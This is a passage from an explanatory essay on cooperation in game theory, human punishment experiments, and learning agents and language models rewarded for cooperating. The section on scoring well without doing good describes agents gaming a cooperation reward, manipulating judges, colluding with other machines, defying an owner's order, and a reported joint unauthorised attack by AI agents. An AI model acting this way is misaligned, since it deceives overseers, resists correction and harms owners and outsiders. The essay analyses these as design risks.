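| **Reds use the shared pool** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.25, 5.25 |
| **Reds use their own pool** | 5.25, 2.25 | 3, 3 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma between the groups, with the shared pool as the cooperative choice. The shared pool also worsens the problem inside each group, since an individual who contributes to it loses 1.25 instead of 1.

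When the groups deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of permanent defection can keep both in the shared pool, as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. The chance may be lower when most dealings stay inside subgroups. A Red may see other Reds every day and a particular Blue only once. The Red can then cheat that Blue without consequence unless other people hear about it and care, and the other Reds may even approve. Artificial agents that dealt mainly with one another could become such a subgroup, with humans outside it.

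Groups can get round this by acting through representatives who do meet regularly, as governments do when they negotiate treaties. The representatives must get the members of their own groups to keep to the agreement. Trade helps by giving both sides more to lose if relations break down. A self-sufficient group has less to lose, and one that is much stronger than its neighbour may expect to get more by force than from the shared pool.

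## What it costs to make others cooperate

Getting a group's members to keep an agreement usually takes rewards or penalties. Even when universal cooperation would be the best outcome and would harm no outsider, the rewards or penalties needed to achieve it can cost more than the cooperation is worth.

Suppose R is 1, S is −1, T is 2 and P is 0. A cooperator who meets a defector gets −1 and the defector gets 2, for a total of 1. If the cooperator then gives up 1 to take 3 away from the defector, they end up with −2 and −1, so the punishment lowers their total by 4, to −3.

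The punishment may still be worthwhile if the defector behaves better afterwards. In this game, anyone who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and gives their partner 2, whatever the partner does. Each switch therefore raises the total by 1, so the punishment has to change four later choices to break even. Tit for tat retaliates by refusing to help in the next round, which lowers the total by only 1. If everyone believes a threat, the loss is smaller still, because nobody has to carry it out.

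Rewards are different. If a player pays 1 to give 3 to a cooperator, the total rises by 2 even if nobody's behaviour changes.

### Players who punish or reward each other

Han, Duong and Perc use these payoffs in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* to model a population of 50. In one version, each player is an unconditional cooperator, a defector or a punisher. In the other, rewarders replace punishers. Punishers and rewarders cooperate, then give up 1 unit of payoff to penalise a partner who defected or to reward one who cooperated.

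Successful strategies spread by imitation. At each step, a random player compares payoffs with another player and may copy that player's strategy. If the other player's payoff is higher by d, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β, the selection intensity, measures how much payoffs influence imitation. When d is 1, the probability is 73% if β is 1 and 52% if β is 0.1. About 1% of the time, the player switches to a random strategy instead.

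Han, Duong and Perc measured cooperation and welfare separately. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, especially when selection was weak and each unit spent on punishing did a lot of damage. Reward usually produced more welfare than punishment. More powerful rewards generally raised welfare, while more powerful punishments usually lowered it.

A simplified population shows why. Suppose it contains only defectors and either punishers or rewarders, who pair up at random, and that 1 unit spent takes away or gives 3. These are the average totals per pair:

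| Share who cooperate | With punishers | With rewarders |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0 | 0 |
| **25%** | −1 | 0.75 |
| **50%** | −1 | 2 |
| **75%** | 0 | 3.75 |
| **100%** | 2 | 6 |

Punishers outscore defectors once they make up more than half of the population. Until they make up more than three-quarters, however, people are no better off on average than if everyone defected. Between those two points, cooperation spreads by imitation even though the total payoff would be higher if nobody cooperated.

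Rewarders are worse than punishers at protecting cooperation because they do not reduce a defector's gains. They are also vulnerable to unconditional cooperators, who receive rewards without giving any. Among rewarders, an unconditional cooperator gets 4 per encounter and a rewarder gets 3. If unconditional cooperators take over, defectors can exploit them. Among punishers, an unconditional cooperator does no better than a punisher unless there are defectors to punish.

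Part of reward's advantage comes from assuming that a reward is worth three times as much to the recipient as to the giver. When two rewarders meet, each gives up 1 and receives 3, so 4 of their total payoff of 6 comes from the rewards. That may be realistic for favours, but cash is normally worth the same to the giver and the recipient. With cash rewards, the rewarders' total would be 2, the same as the punishers'. Rewards would still be less wasteful than punishments, because transferring cash leaves the total payoff unchanged, while each punishment in this example reduces it by 4.

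The level of cooperation also depends on selection intensity. When selection is very weak, the three strategies are about equally common, so about two-thirds of players cooperate even if the penalties are useless. When selection is strong, cooperation stays very low under both schemes, even if each unit spent changes the other player's payoff by 5.

*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) adds an institution that can subsidise ordinary cooperators, rewarders, punishers or any combination of them. Punishers again sustained cooperation best, but they destroyed more value than rewarders did for the same amount of enforcement. Subsidising ordinary cooperators did not raise welfare, since they do not discipline defectors.

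### Leaving it to an institution

Han, Duong and Perc also model an institution that does all the rewarding or punishing, while the players only cooperate or defect. An institution with an efficiency of 0.7 changes a player's payoff by 0.7 for each unit it spends. The institution's spending counts against welfare.

If rewards and penalties are equally efficient, a reward produces as much cooperation as a penalty of the same size. This is because imitation depends only on the gap between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs, and adding 1 to every cooperator's payoff narrows that gap as much as taking 1 from every defector's. But rewards left welfare positive over a much wider range of sizes and efficiencies than penalties, which did so only when their efficiency was above 2.

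Welfare didn't always peak where cooperation did:

| | Best change in payoff | Cooperation at that point |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward, efficiency 0.7** | about 1.2 | about 50% |
| **Penalty, efficiency 3** | about 1.6 | about 80% |

At an efficiency of 0.7, the institution spends 1.71 to deliver a reward of 1.2, which wastes 0.51. Each cooperator adds 1 to the total, so the net gain is 0.49 per cooperator, or about 0.24 per person if half the population cooperates. If a reward of 2 would get everyone to cooperate, it would waste 0.86 per cooperator and leave a gain of only 0.14 per person.

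Each penalty lowers welfare by 2.13, because the defector loses 1.6 and the institution spends 0.53 to impose it. A penalty that eliminated defection would cost nothing, since there would be nobody to punish, but defection never quite disappears in the model because players occasionally switch strategies at random. Once most players cooperate, a harsher penalty deters few others and takes more from each remaining defector.

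### When the two aims coincide

Two later papers treat the institution's problem mathematically. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, consider rewards in the Donation Game, where a cooperator pays a cost to give their partner a larger benefit. The payoffs above are one example, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. In their numerical examples, whether one reward can maximise both cooperation and welfare depends on efficiency:

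- If the efficiency is 1, rewards only move money around. The reward with the highest welfare then also gives the most cooperation, provided selection is strong enough.
- If the efficiency is below 1 and selection is weak, the best reward for welfare is none at all. With stronger selection, there is a best reward above zero.
- If the efficiency is above 1, bigger rewards always end up raising both welfare and cooperation.

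The last case only weakly supports maximising cooperation. Once nearly everyone cooperates, further gains come from an institution that turns each unit it spends into more than one, which it could also do by giving money to defectors.

Nguyen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours and copying the most successful. In one scheme, the institution rewarded only cooperators who had few cooperative neighbours. Among the rewards that kept cooperation above 90%, the cheapest was about 2.6 per cooperator, but a reward of 3.0 produced the highest welfare. An institution can therefore spend too little as well as too much. The result shows that minimising spending doesn't always maximise welfare, but it doesn't show that high cooperation reduces welfare.

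The other paper, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, adds penalties and the Public Goods Game, in which people contribute to a shared pot. It proves that the best reward is either zero or close to the amount that cancels the disadvantage of cooperating. The approximation improves as selection gets stronger. With 100 players, a cost of 1, a benefit of 2 and an efficiency of 0.8, the amount that cancels the disadvantage is about 1.28 per cooperator.

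The same is true of penalties, but the best penalty was often zero in the paper's simulations. To get a positive best penalty, the researchers used a benefit 25 times the cost. They also prove that if rewards and penalties are equally efficient, rewards give at least as much welfare as penalties at every level of spending per recipient, provided the efficiency isn't extremely low. For 100 players, the minimum efficiency is about 0.09.

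These proofs add up welfare only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors, so they miss the benefits that continue once everyone cooperates. When the reward exactly cancels the disadvantage of cooperating, neither strategy is ahead and the mixed period tends to last longer, which raises the total without making anyone better off in a given round. The proofs also leave out the state where penalties are cheapest, since an institution has nobody to punish when everyone cooperates but would still have to reward them all. The 2024 model avoids these problems by averaging over every state of the population.

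Both later papers also give a formula for the reward needed to reach a given long-run level of cooperation. It can be used to work out welfare with the fully cooperative periods included. Here are the results for the same 100 players, with an efficiency of 0.8, a selection intensity of 0.1 and only very rare random switches:

| Long-run cooperation | Spending per cooperator | Welfare per person |
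|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 1.28 | 0.37 |
| **90%** | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| **96%** | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| **99%** | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| **99.9%** | 2.15 | 0.57 |

Welfare is highest at about 96% cooperation. Aiming for 99% lowers it only slightly, so here the aims of high welfare and high cooperation nearly coincide. But the required reward grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so an institution that kept raising its target towards 100% would eventually wipe out all the benefit.

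### Experiments in which people can punish

People don't always behave like the players in these models. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that participants punished free riders heavily even when doing so cost them money and brought no material benefit. The further someone fell below the group's standard, the more heavily others punished them.

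*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) reports a later experiment in which groups played six rounds of a public goods game without punishment and six with it. Contributions fell over the first six rounds, then rose quickly once people could punish. They rose even though nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not benefit if a free rider later contributed more. Fehr and Gächter think the immediate cause of such punishment is anger or similar feelings towards free riders. If so, people may punish even when it does too little good to justify the cost.

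Higher contributions don't show that the groups earned more. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) lists the 2002 experiment among several in which punishment lowered average earnings. It cites others in which punishment made no significant difference, and only one in which it raised earnings.

In their own experiment, 104 people from colleges around Boston played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in some sessions and 3 in others. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner. In half the sessions, players could instead pay 1 unit to make their partner lose 4.

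| Benefit to partner | Punishment available | Cooperative moves | Punishing moves | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | No | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| **2** | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| **3** | No | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
| **3** | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

A cooperative move raises the pair's total earnings by 1 or 2, depending on the session, a defection leaves the total unchanged, and a punishment lowers it by 5. In the sessions where cooperating added 1, the option to punish more than doubled cooperation, but each punishment cancelled the gains from five cooperative moves. In both types of session, Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average earnings between games with and without the option to punish.

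Players who punished more tended to earn less, and the five top earners in the sessions with the smaller benefit never punished. They might have been lucky to meet cooperative partners, so Dreber and colleagues looked at how players responded to a defection. Players more likely to punish it earned less, while the most successful players tended to defect in return. This is still a correlation, and people who are quick to punish may also play badly in other ways.

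*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) tested whether punishment would work better if some players were stronger than others, and found that it didn't. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and punishing them sometimes provoked retaliation.

### Larger groups and longer games

*When Punishment Pays* objects that pairs don't need a separate way to punish, because they can use tit for tat. In a larger group, someone who retaliates by withholding a contribution hurts everyone, including people who contributed.

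In the shared-pot example from the first section, a contribution of 10 gives 7.5 to each of the four people. Someone who withholds it to punish one free rider keeps an extra 2.5 but takes 7.5 from each of the other three, so the group's total falls by 20. If they could instead pay 2.5 to take 7.5 from the free rider alone, the total would fall by only 10, and the other contributors would lose nothing. Targeted punishment can therefore reduce the group's total by less than withholding contributions does, but it still has to change enough later behaviour to make up for the loss.

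Punishment is more likely to raise a group's earnings in a long game. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) compared public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment clearly benefited groups in the longer games. Most of the punishing happens early, while the extra cooperation can last until the end. Dreber and colleagues had acknowledged that punishment might raise earnings in longer experiments.

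*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* found the same pattern over 40 rounds. In the early rounds, groups that could punish earned less than groups that could only express disapproval and less than groups with no sanctions, though the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Earnings in the groups that could punish then rose steadily, while those in the groups with no sanctions showed no upward trend.

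So *Winners don't punish* is too strong as a general rule. But the results of the long games depend on people punishing mainly free riders, which they don't always do. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments in 16 cities. In some cities, participants punished high contributors about as much as low contributors, and in some this cancelled the increase in cooperation that punishment usually produces.

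Paying someone else to punish can also reduce cooperation. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports experiments in which one player decided how much money to share with another, and a third could punish the first. Players could share less when the third player was paid to punish. Yet when 399 recipients chose the conditions they would play under, aiming to get as much as possible, the most popular choice was a paid punisher, picked by 42.5%.

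Even well-aimed punishment can enforce a rule that isn't worth following. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, groups of four played a version of the public goods game in which contributing did not benefit the group. Participants still paid to punish one another, and they punished low contributors more than high ones. In one set of groups, average contributions were 5.6 units a round with punishment and 1.6 without it. In another, where contributions were worth less, the averages were 3.4 and 0.7.

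## Learning machines rewarded for cooperating

An institution that rewards people for cooperating has to find the money, but the designer of a learning machine doesn't, because the machine's reward is only a number in a program. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually favours the actions that bring the highest total over time. A designer who wants cooperation can add, say, 5 to that number whenever the program cooperates.

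Two better-known ways to give a machine moral principles are to write rules for it and to have it infer people's values from their behaviour. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, describe problems with both. Rules may contradict each other or miss unforeseen cases. A program that learns everything from experience may settle into inefficient habits or engage in "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a reward that only approximates what its designers wanted. Tennant and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which people choose a principle and write it as a reward, and the program learns by trial and error how to act on it. They leave open which principle to choose.

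### Moral theories as formulas

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) expresses several principles as rewards for learners playing a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the table below, M is the learner's payoff in the current round and O is its partner's.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| **Selfish** | M |
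| **Utilitarian** | M + O |
| **Equality** | 1 − (difference between M and O) / (M + O) |
| **Norm-following** | −5 for defecting on a partner whose last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0 |
| **Kindness** | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

The kindness agent is the closest of the five to a machine that maximises cooperation, because its reward depends only on its own move. It gets 5 for cooperating whether its partner cooperates or defects. By contrast, the utilitarian agent's reward for cooperating drops from 6 to 4 when its partner defects, and the equality agent's drops from 1 to 0. In a fixed pair, the kindness agent learns to always cooperate.

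Tennant and colleagues call the norm-following agent "Deontological", after moral theories that judge acts by rules rather than results. They describe its rule as conditional cooperation, but the formula only penalises defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. If the partner has just defected, the agent gets 0 whatever it does. An agent that always cooperates would therefore get the same perfect score of 0 as one that plays tit for tat.

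### What the rewards lead to in pairs

The same three researchers had earlier put moral learners in pairs to play repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the volunteer's dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Much of the learners' expected behaviour follows from the formulas, assuming that each learner considers one round at a time and settles on a move it can't improve on, given its partner's move. The prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs above. In the volunteer's dilemma, two flatmates have lost power. Each gets 10 if it comes back, but a flatmate who calls the company loses 4. If neither calls, each gets 1. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who catch a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0.

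Each cell gives the pair's total payoff, with the lower of the two payoffs in brackets. Some pairs could settle on either of two results.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two kindness agents** | 6 (3) | 12 (6) | 8 (4) |
| **Kindness and selfish** | 4 (0) | 16 (6) | 8 (4) |
| **Two utilitarian agents** | 6 (3) | 16 (6) | 8 (4) or 6 (3) |
| **Two equality agents** | 6 (3) or 2 (1) | 12 (6) or 2 (1) | 8 (4) or 6 (3) |
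| **Two selfish agents** | 2 (1) | 16 (6) | 8 (4) or 6 (3) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, kindness agents do well with each other, but a selfish partner exploits them. In the volunteer's dilemma, two kindness agents both make the phone call, so a kindness agent and a selfish one would reach a higher total. Equality agents never reach the highest total in that game, because it requires one flatmate to get more than the other. They may even settle on mutual defection, which gives both players the same payoff.

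The kindness reward does best in the Stag Hunt. A kindness agent hunts the stag whatever its partner does, so even a selfish partner gains by joining in. Every pair without a kindness agent can get stuck hunting hares, including two utilitarians, who are in the same position as Whiff and Poof. Rewarding cooperation for its own sake therefore has an advantage when the obstacle is mistrust and nobody is tempted to exploit a cooperator.

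Real learners are less predictable because they take later rounds into account, sometimes move at random, and learn alongside partners whose behaviour is also changing.

### Learners who choose their partners

In the 2024 experiments, Tennant and colleagues grouped 16 learners of nine types. Five were the types described above, and four were anti-social, such as an aggressive agent that got a reward of 5 for defecting and an agent that tried to minimise the total payoff. Eight of the learners were of one type, and there was one of each other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every learner looked at what the others had done last, chose a partner and played one round.

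Cooperation was highest in the populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, where about 70% of players cooperated by the end. The lower payoff in each pair averaged around 1.5 there, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 where most agents were selfish, norm-following or anti-social.

This result can't show that rewarding cooperation is better than rewarding total payoff, because the two are equivalent in this game. Each cooperative move adds exactly 2 to the pair's total, which is 2 if neither agent cooperates, 4 if one does and 6 if both do. With the earlier payoffs of 10, 4, 1 and 0, two utilitarian agents would have a reason to take turns defecting, but two kindness agents would not.

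Being surrounded by cooperators did little to make the selfish agent cooperate. When utilitarian agents were in the majority, its cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training. It cooperated most when equality agents were in the majority, at close to 40%, about the same rate as the equality agents themselves.

The norm-following agents learned to cooperate almost all the time. Yet when norm-following agents were in the majority, only about 60% of players cooperated, because they kept choosing the aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents as partners, which repeatedly defected on them. The norm-following agents ended up with the lowest game payoffs of any type, though their moral rewards were often high.

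Tennant and colleagues explain this by the wording of the norm. It forbids defecting on a cooperator, so the safest partner is one who never cooperates. Even an agent that had learned to cooperate risked breaking the norm, because every learner moved at random 5% of the time and so defected by accident in about 2.5% of rounds. Those accidents brought an average penalty of 0.125 per round with a cooperative partner and none with a constant defector. By choosing defectors as partners, the agents avoided breaking the norm but gave the defectors high payoffs.

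Tennant and colleagues themselves call the model a stark simplification. It is early work with small programs that have two moves to choose from.

### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant and colleagues later used similar rewards to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further. According to *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), which builds on that work, the reward has two parts:

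R = payoff from the game + α × moral score for the action

The weight α determines how much the moral score counts, so the model can learn a compromise between doing well in the game and behaving morally. The kindness agent can't learn this compromise because it isn't rewarded for its own payoff.

A model card hosted by the company FriendliAI gives a small example of how unpredictable the result can be. The training added a penalty, with a weight of 0.75, for defecting on a partner who had just cooperated, and the practice partner played tit for tat. One small model, Gemma-2-2B, learned strict reciprocity, copying its partner's last move. Another, Mistral-7B, learned to cooperate almost always, even after its partner defected. This is weak evidence, since a model card is a developer's own description. But the difference is unsurprising, because the penalty doesn't cover how to treat a defector.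 Tit for tat also never defects first, so a model that cooperates with it gets almost no practice in responding to unprovoked defection.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* tests a different approach, which rewards the model's reasoning and leaves out the moral score for its action. A second language model marks the reasoning from 0 to 4, based on its quality, whether it follows a moral framework consistently and whether it supports the chosen action, with a penalty for gaming the test. The researchers have not checked these marks against human moral judgements, and a model could learn to write whatever earns high marks.

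*Pedagogical Games* reports the most encouraging result. It trained a language model on multiplayer numerical games that contained no moral language, then tested it in unrelated interactive environments, where harmful actions fell by 35% in the best case. So a disposition that a model learns in games can sometimes carry over to other situations. Repeated public goods games had this effect but two-player reciprocity games didn't, and the games had to be about as complex as the model could handle. The study is useful partly because it measured harm rather than just counting cooperative moves.

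### Which language models cooperate?

Most studies of language models in social dilemmas use models that were not specially trained to cooperate. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) scored models from 0 to 1 on how morally they behaved in a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game about green production. Each model played with other language models and with simple programs that always cooperated or always defected. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher overall than DeepSeek-R1. They also behaved more consistently in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent in the prisoner's dilemma. A model's behaviour in one game is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat partners in another.

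DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. This is not very surprising, since a model that works out the payoffs is more likely to find that keeping the money earns it more. In a long repeated game, though, reasoning may encourage cooperation by showing a selfish player what it would lose later by defecting. Models also differ in their training and instructions, so comparing one with another can't isolate the effect of reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

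Two 2026 studies suggest that language models often fail to adjust to what is happening around them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a theory that sorts players by how many steps of "what do they expect me to do?" they work through, and finds that the models' number of steps stays fixed. In one of its games, four players each had 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each of them. Contributing a token therefore cost its owner 0.6 and added 0.6 to the group's total. When the players could pay to punish one another, contributions fell slightly. People in the original human study responded differently, so a designer who copies a human institution can't assume that machines will respond to it as people do.

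The other study, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), reports that language-model agents cooperated without adapting in a collective-risk dilemma. In this type of game, a group has to collect a certain amount to avert a disaster, and anything beyond that amount is wasted. For example, if six players have 40 each and need 120 between them, they can avert the disaster by giving 20 each and keep the other 20. Giving 30 each would make them no safer and leave each with only 10. A cooperator who doesn't adapt may go on giving after the target is out of reach or already met.

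### Does more cooperation bring better results?

In most of these games, maximising cooperation does produce the best outcome, because the researchers chose games in which every contribution raises the group's total payoff. Even then, the average level of cooperation can be a bad measure of how well a group has done.

Take the public goods game in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), an experiment with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Ten agents start with 10 tokens each. In each of ten rounds, they choose what share of their current wealth to put into a pot, which the game triples and divides equally. Since the agents can reinvest their gains, their wealth compounds. These are the results if all ten agents follow the same plan:

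| Plan | Average share contributed | Final wealth of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing in any round** | 0% | 10 |
| **Everything in five rounds, nothing in the other five** | 50% | 2,430 |
| **Half in every round** | 50% | 10,240 |
| **Everything in every round** | 100% | 590,490 |

Full cooperation is by far the best plan here, so this case isn't a counterexample to the claim that cooperation is best. But two groups with the same cooperation rate can finish with very different amounts of wealth, and a group that cooperates half as much as another can end up with less than a fiftieth of the other's wealth. Comparisons between models should therefore include earnings as well as cooperation rates.

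### How to score well without doing good

An agent told to maximise cooperative acts has an incentive to find whatever counts as one and do it as often as possible. The incentives follow from the reward, though nobody has shown a deployed system doing everything described below.

One strategy is to look for situations with many chances to cooperate. The kindness agent would get a reward of 5 for one joint repair worth 1,000 to a town and 250 for fifty trivial favours worth 1 each, so if it had to choose, it would choose the favours. A delivery robot with the same reward could split a single handover into ten. It would also have no reason to permanently fix a problem that kept giving it chances to help.

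Something similar may have happened by accident in the mixed populations. Kindness agents defected increasingly often early on, although defecting never earned them anything in that round. Tennant and colleagues say that defecting at that stage made an agent more likely to be chosen as a partner. Each game is another chance to earn 5, so a kindness agent could gain by defecting for a while to get more games. Later, many players learned to avoid defectors, and the kindness agents went back to cooperating.

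Another strategy is for the agent to change what gets counted as cooperation. In a game with two buttons, the designer decides in advance which one means "cooperate". In open-ended work, another program or a person has to judge whether an act was cooperative, and the agent may learn to influence that judgement. It could describe an ordinary action as a generous concession, or stage a disagreement so that it can be seen to compromise. A rule in the early program Eurisko used a similar shortcut when it took credit for other rules' discoveries.

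The most worrying possibility is that the agent sides with other machines against people. Two programs can exchange thousands of small favours in the time a person takes to read one message. Suppose an agent predicts 10,000 cooperative exchanges with another program tomorrow, and its owner asks it to stop dealing with that program. Obeying would be one cooperative act, but the agent would lose the 10,000 exchanges. The pricing agents that kept prices high also cooperated with each other and not with their customers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a large number of AI agents had acted together in an unauthorised attack on another company's systems.

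A designer could respond by counting only cooperation with people, limiting how much reward an agent can earn in a day, or weighting each act by the good it does. With the first two, an agent could still earn reward for many useless favours. The third is much better, but it replaces the count of cooperative acts with a measure of benefit.

### The case for cooperative dispositions

Designers still have reason to consider cooperation. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, and its researchers have a good argument that giving each agent nearly the right goals isn't enough.

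The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* with two agents that each provide part of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 100, in steps of 10, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent is rewarded mainly for the quality of the whole service, but also gets a small bonus of 22 if its own part is the worse one, or 11 if the two parts are equally good.

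If both choose 100, each gets 111. An agent that drops to 90 while the other stays at 100 gets 112. The other agent can then match it and get 101, or drop to 80 and get 102. The same incentive to go lower exists at every level above 0, so neither agent would change its choice only when both choose 0, where each gets 11. The service is then worthless, even though the agents' goals were almost perfectly in line with good service.

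A mild concern for the partner would prevent this. Suppose each agent adds 5% of the other's payoff to its own. Staying at 100 is then worth 111 + 5.55 = 116.55, while dropping to 90 is worth 112 + 4.5 = 116.5. Any weight above 1/21 on the other's payoff is enough to make staying better. This supports training cooperative dispositions, since even a crude, weak one could protect a lot of value.

The weight an agent must give its partner's payoff varies from game to game. In Conitzer's version of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent must value its partner's payoff at least half as much as its own to no longer gain by defecting. In the quality game, a small concern for others isn't enough to raise quality once both agents have reached 0. If one agent raised its own part to 10, its payoff would fall from 11 to 0 and the service would remain as bad as before, so both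 would have to improve together.

Conitzer himself asks whether giving agents prosocial inclinations is a real solution or "wishful thinking". Several of his other suggestions work even if the agents are selfish, because they change the situation instead:

- **Commit in small steps.** Two programs take turns adding an irrevocable line, "with probability 40%, cooperate; otherwise go to the next line". If one program stops after the other's first line, it gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.8, which is less than the 2 it can get by carrying on to full cooperation. The steps must be small enough. If the first line had a probability of 60%, stopping would bring 2.2.
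- **Link separate dealings.** In one example, two agents serve on two committees. Repetition can't sustain cooperation in either committee on its own, or in both together if the same agent always chairs. It can if each agent chairs one, because each then has something to lose.

A disposition works even when nobody has set up such an arrangement, but it is easier to exploit, as the kindness agents' encounters with selfish partners show.

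### Other goals a designer could choose

Designers who stop using a count of cooperation as the machine's goal still have to give it another one. Suppose two delivery robots from different firms can travel in convoy along a busy pavement, take separate streets or stay in their depots. Their choice affects fifty pedestrians.

| Plan | Gain for each robot's firm | Loss for each pedestrian | Social welfare |
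|---|---|---|---|
| **Convoy** | 10 | 1 | −30 |
| **Separate streets** | 6 | 0.1 | 7 |
| **Stay in depots** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If travelling in convoy counts as cooperating, robots that maximise cooperation choose the worst plan.

Robots that maximise *social welfare* take separate streets. This is the most direct objective, because it includes the pedestrians and doesn't depend on which moves are called cooperation. It also needs the most information: who is affected, how much each person gains or loses, and how to compare a firm's profit with a pedestrian's lost time. Mistakes in these inputs can lead to a worse choice. If the robots' sensors detect only five of the fifty pedestrians, the convoy appears to be worth 15 and separate streets 11.5, so the robots choose the convoy. A robot that maximises total payoff will also accept exploitation in cases like Leben's Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma,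 and it may accept a serious loss to one person in exchange for many small gains to others.

*Conditional cooperation* requires much less information about consequences. The robot only needs information about how its partner has behaved or will behave. Conitzer describes a program by Caspar Oesterheld that, unlike FairBot, doesn't need to search for proofs. With a small probability, say 10%, the program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulations happens to stop and cooperate. Every program in the chain then copies the one after it, so both cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 10% of the time.

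This works if the partner's code is available and accurate. When agents have to rely on news of one another's past behaviour, delays make cooperation harder to sustain. Moon and Conitzer studied agents in networks where word of a defection takes time to spread, so punishment comes late. On random networks, they found a sharp change from complete cooperation to complete defection as conditions varied. A fairly small change in conditions could therefore cause cooperation to collapse.

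Conditional cooperation also does nothing to protect outsiders. Two robots that are both willing to join the convoy will keep joining it, and the pedestrians can't retaliate.

A third objective is to *cooperate within limits*, pursuing mutual gains only in ways that don't harm outsiders beyond a certain point. This needs less information than maximising social welfare, since the robot only has to check whether it is about to exceed the limit. But someone must decide what the limit is. If no pedestrian may lose anything, the robots stay in their depots, and everyone misses a worthwhile delivery service. With a limit of 0.5 each, the robots take separate streets. With a limit of 1 each, the convoy is allowed, even though fifty losses of 1 add up to more than the firms gain. A limit on the total loss would prevent this, but the robot would again have to count the pedestrians.

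Limits also depend on a definition of harm. Tennant and colleagues point out that nobody has found a general one for robots, because harm takes different forms in different settings. They also cite an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stood still, leaving its human colleague in danger, because any move would have broken one of its laws. Researchers have since seen "ethical" robots get stuck in similar deadlocks. A limit can be safer than a badly measured total when the harm is severe and easy to recognise, such as hitting a pedestrian. It is less useful against harms that are small, spread out or slow to appear, like the slightly higher price each customer pays to a cartel.
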